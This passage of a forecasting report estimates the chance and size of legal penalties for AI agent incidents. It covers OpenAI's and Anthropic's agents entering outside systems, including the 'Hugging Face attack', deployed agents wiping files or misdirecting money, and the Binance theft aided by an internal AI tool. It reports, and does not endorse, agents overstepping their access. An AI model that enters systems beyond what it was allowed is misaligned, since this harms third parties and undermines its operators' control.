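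### When a developer's agent enters outside systems

The forecast for a future incident uses the four stages of the expected penalty and adds a fifth, the chance that the penalty comes within three years. Each stage has a low, a central and a high value.

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident becomes known | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | OpenAI had disclosed 27 of more than 80 losses of control; at most one of Anthropic's three victims had noticed |
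| Someone opens a case | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | Authorities are known to be examining at least 4 of about 30 public incidents |
| The case ends in a penalty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | American courts dismissed 40% of suits over malicious breaches; the ICO fined about 1% of the breaches it investigated |
| The penalty survives appeal | 0.78 | 0.9 | 1 | At least 78% of the ICO's recent breach fines, by value, were final; settlements usually last |
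| It comes within three years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Seven of eight well-known breach penalties did; the law on agents is less settled |
| **Chance of a penalty** | **0.05%** | **1.1%** | **15%** | |

The four incidents under examination are the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three intrusions. The European Commission asked both companies about a series of incidents in October, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Four out of 30 is 13%, close to the central value. The high value is 40% because the FTC's subpoenas may cover many more incidents.

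The values for the third stage depend most on judgement. The ICO's 1% is too low for an agent incident, because several other authorities and private plaintiffs can also act. The 60% of American suits that survived dismissal is an upper limit, because some of those suits still ended without a payment.

The totals in the low and high columns are extreme because they would be right only if the estimates for every stage were wrong in the same direction. A range of about 0.3% to 4% is more realistic.

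If there is a penalty, its median size might be $10 million, about five times Cruise's $2.1 million penalty and a fifth of the $52 million Marriott paid the states. About nine in ten penalties would exceed $400,000, which is California's maximum if each of 80 incidents counts as one violation. A European fine is a good guide to the high end, the amount that about one penalty in ten would exceed.

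### A European fine, scaled from the ceiling

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover. The four ICO fines with a known maximum ranged from 3.0% of that maximum for Marriott to 14.5% for Capita, with a median of 3.8%.

Anthropic gave its revenue in May as a "run-rate" of $47 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A run-rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so at a fast-growing company it exceeds the past year's turnover. But turnover might well have caught up by the time of any fine.

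| Yearly turnover | Ceiling (3%) | At Marriott's share of the ceiling (3.0%) | At the median share (3.8%) | At Capita's share (14.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion (illustration) | €600m | €18m | €23m | €87m |
| $47 billion (Anthropic's run-rate) | $1.41bn | $42m | $54m | $204m |

The European Commission might use its new powers more boldly than the ICO, though its first two fines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, give little sign of that. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, each under 2% of the maximum. Heavy losses might also reduce a fine, as Capita's thin profits did. Anthropic reported a $42 billion loss in its prospectus, according to a headline in Free Press Journal.

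Rounding Capita's share gives a high-end penalty of $200 million. A common approximation for the mean of a skewed quantity weights the low figure at 30%, the median at 40% and the high figure at 30%, which gives about $64 million here. Multiplying this by the 1.1% chance of a penalty gives an expected penalty of about $730,000 per incident, including incidents that never come to light.

### The Hugging Face attack

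This incident has already passed the first two stages. Several authorities are pursuing it, so the estimate needs a separate chain for each authority. The three-year period after the attack ends in July 2029.

| Who might collect | Case goes ahead | Ends in a penalty | Survives appeal | Comes by July 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 41% |
| European Commission | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
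| Other states, the FTC and private plaintiffs | | | | | 20% |

The 0.6 for California is the share of American breach suits that courts did not dismiss. California has subpoena power and the attack is admitted, so it should do at least as well as an ordinary plaintiff, but its nuisance theory is new. For the Commission, the 0.7 reflects Stanciuc's report that proceedings could open in December, the 0.3 reflects OpenAI's argument that the Act exempts research, and the 0.8 reflects the ICO's record on appeals. The other figures are judgements. The 20% excludes any settlement mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

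A reasonable estimate of the probability of at least one penalty is 50%, with a range of 30% to 70%. If the three chances were independent, the probability would be 1 − (0.595 × 0.916 × 0.8), or 56%. The estimate is lower because all three depend on the same evidence about what OpenAI knew.

The median penalty would be about $50 million, close to Marriott's settlement with the states. The low end is Cruise's $2.1 million, and the high end is $575 million, the minimum Equifax agreed to pay. Those figures give a mean of about $193 million and an expected penalty of about $97 million.

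California could push the maximum well beyond the high end. Its complaint names 100 unidentified defendants besides the two OpenAI entities, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Plaintiffs in California often include such placeholders so they can add defendants later. If the state identified ten of them and won against all twelve defendants, the maximum for each violation would rise from $5,000 to $30,000.

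### Which assumption moves the result most

The next table shows how the forecast for a future incident changes when one assumption varies and the rest stay at their central values. With every assumption at its central value, the expected penalty is $730,000.

| Assumption changed | Expected penalty at its low value | Expected penalty at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Average size: $2.1 million to $575 million | $24,000 | $6.5 million |
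| Someone opens a case: 0.05 to 0.4 | $240,000 | $1.9 million |
| The case ends in a penalty: 0.1 to 0.6 | $240,000 | $1.5 million |
| The incident becomes known: 0.2 to 0.7 | $420,000 | $1.5 million |
| It comes within three years: 0.6 to 0.9 | $550,000 | $820,000 |
| The penalty survives appeal: 0.78 to 1 | $630,000 | $810,000 |

The expected penalty depends far more on the size of the penalty than on any of the probabilities. Using Equifax's settlement instead of Cruise's total fines multiplies the expected penalty by more than 270, whereas varying the most uncertain probability changes it by a factor of eight. The size of the penalty depends largely on how courts count violations.

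The estimated chance of paying any penalty depends most on the assumed chance that someone opens a case. An authority can quickly make a case more or less likely by hiring investigators or changing its priorities.

### When a deployed agent harms its user or a customer

When a shop's agent wipes a supplier's files, or a bank's agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the victim usually notices, can often name the responsible firm, and has lost something a court can value. But many losses will be too small to justify a lawsuit, and a contract may limit what the victim can recover. The forecast counts a payment by either the developer or the deployer.

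| Stage | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident becomes known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Judgement; victims see the damage but may not know that an agent caused it |
| Someone opens a case | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | About 4% of reported American breaches led to a federal suit, or about 13% where people had lost money |
| The case ends in a penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | The 40% dismissal rate, with a reduction for contract terms |
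| Last two stages combined | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.9 | As for a developer's agent |
| **Chance of a penalty** | **0.07%** | **1.4%** | **7%** | |

The median payment might be $200,000, as in American breach cases. A high-end figure is $10 million, roughly what CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company could owe Delta. These figures give a mean payment of about $3 million and an expected penalty of about $44,000.

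These figures are for a single incident with one or a few victims. If a fault repeats across thousands of customers, a state attorney general could sue, as Florida's did over ChatGPT. In June 2026 the state sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. Strict liability would spare the state from proving carelessness. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that the attorney general has threatened penalties in the billions. At $10,000 each, $1 billion would require 100,000 violations. The suit concerns a chatbot's conversations rather than an agent's actions, but a state could bring the same claims over an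 agent that harmed consumers.

### When an outsider hijacks a firm's agent

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Together, these helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallets that hold the exchange's cryptocurrency. Investigators suspected North Korean hackers, according to *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

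It is unclear whether the "internal AI tool" Binance describes took actions by itself or only gave the hackers information. If it only informed them, the theft was an ordinary intrusion aided by AI. Either way, incidents of this kind resemble breaches more closely than the other two kinds do, because the firm is the target and its fault lies in weak defences.

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Basis |
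|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident becomes known | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 | Judgement; CISA's economists found no defensible estimate of unreported incidents |
| Someone opens a case | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.24 | The ICO investigated about 2% of reported breaches; class actions followed 5% to 24% of known American ones |
| The case ends in a penalty | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | The 40% dismissal rate, with a reduction because some surviving suits bring no payment |
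| Last two stages combined | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.9 | As for a developer's agent |
| **Chance of a penalty** | **0.04%** | **2.0%** | **12%** | |

The median penalty might be $700,000, between the American median of $200,000 and the ICO's median of £1.8 million. A high-end penalty would be about $20 million, slightly more than Capita's fine. The expected penalty is about $130,000.

Binance is far from typical. The theft is public and very large, so a case in some country is likely, perhaps 70%. A case has an even chance of ending in payment. After the usual allowance for appeals and delay, the probability of a penalty within three years is about 25%. The median penalty might be $20 million and the high end $100 million, which is close to South Korea's fine on SK Telecom.

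Those sizes look small beside a $6.3 billion theft because Binance appears to have absorbed most of the loss. It had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). If the 98% is measured by value, about $127 million was still missing. Customers who got their money back have little to sue over, but a regulator could still penalize Binance for its weak controls.

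### Penalties beside revenue and safety spending

| Incident | Chance of a penalty within three years | Median if it comes | High end | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's agent enters outside systems | 1.1% | $10m | $200m | $730,000 |
| Hugging Face attack | 50% | $50m | $575m | $97m |
| Deployed agent harms a user or customer | 1.4% | $200,000 | $10m | $44,000 |
| Outsider hijacks a firm's agent | 2.0% | $700,000 | $20m | $130,000 |
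| Binance theft | 25% | $20m | $100m | $10m |

A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in $730,000 about every eight minutes. It would take in the expected penalty of $97 million for the Hugging Face attack in about 18 hours, and the high-end penalty of $575 million in four and a half days.

Few safety costs are public, but OpenAI's search of its training and testing records costs more than half a million dollars a day. The expected penalty for one future intrusion would cover about a day and a half of that search, while the expected penalty for the Hugging Face attack would cover about six months. The expected penalty for an ordinary incident is therefore too small to explain what OpenAI is already spending, but the Hugging Face attack could explain it, as could the company's own interest in controlling its agents.

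A developer with many incidents faces a higher expected total than the table shows. With 80 intrusions a year, the expected total would be about $58 million, although an authority would probably combine the intrusions into one case and seek less than the sum of 80 separate penalties.

### Market odds and the rulings to watch

No forecaster or prediction market appears to have published odds on a penalty for an agent incident. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket have bet on Anthropic's share listing, and in early September they gave the company about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first trading day, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A $600 million fine would be 0.03% of that value, so the share price will be almost useless for estimating how likely investors think a fine is.

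Court and regulatory decisions will be more useful. The first five rows below show how much each decision should change the estimated chance that OpenAI pays a penalty for the Hugging Face attack.

| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A court dismisses California's suit | Down 26 percentage points |
| A court lets both of California's claims proceed | Up 10 points |
| The Commission opens proceedings | Up 2 points |
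| The Commission opens proceedings and decides that the AI Act covers the tests | Up 7 points |
| The Commission drops its inquiry | Down 4 points |
| A California court counts one violation for each person misled | High-end penalty for Hugging Face rises from $575 million to about $2.5 billion |
| A court finds that earlier warnings made OpenAI's access "knowing" in the nonprofit's suit | Chance for a future intrusion rises from 1.1% to about 1.7% |
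| Delta proves gross negligence by CrowdStrike | High-end penalty for harm to a customer rises from $10 million to perhaps $50 million |

The changes in the first five rows come from rerunning the calculation for Hugging Face, and those in the last two are judgements. A dismissal would cut California's chance of collecting from 41% to about 5%, rather than to zero, because an appeal is possible. A ruling that both claims can proceed would raise the chance that the case ends in a penalty from 60% to 80%. A decision that the AI Act covers the tests would double the Commission's chance of imposing a fine once it has opened a case.

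The ruling on how to count violations would have the largest effect on the size of the expected penalty. If New Mexico's judgment against Meta were cut by 90%, $2.5 billion would remain. Using that figure as the high end would raise the expected penalty for Hugging Face from $97 million to about $385 million, even if the chance of a penalty stayed at 50%.

The forecast should also fall as time passes without a penalty. Of the seven well-known breach penalties that came within three years of discovery, six came within 29 months. If OpenAI has paid nothing by December 2028, 29 months after the attack, the chance that it will have to pay by July 2029 falls from 50% to about 12%.
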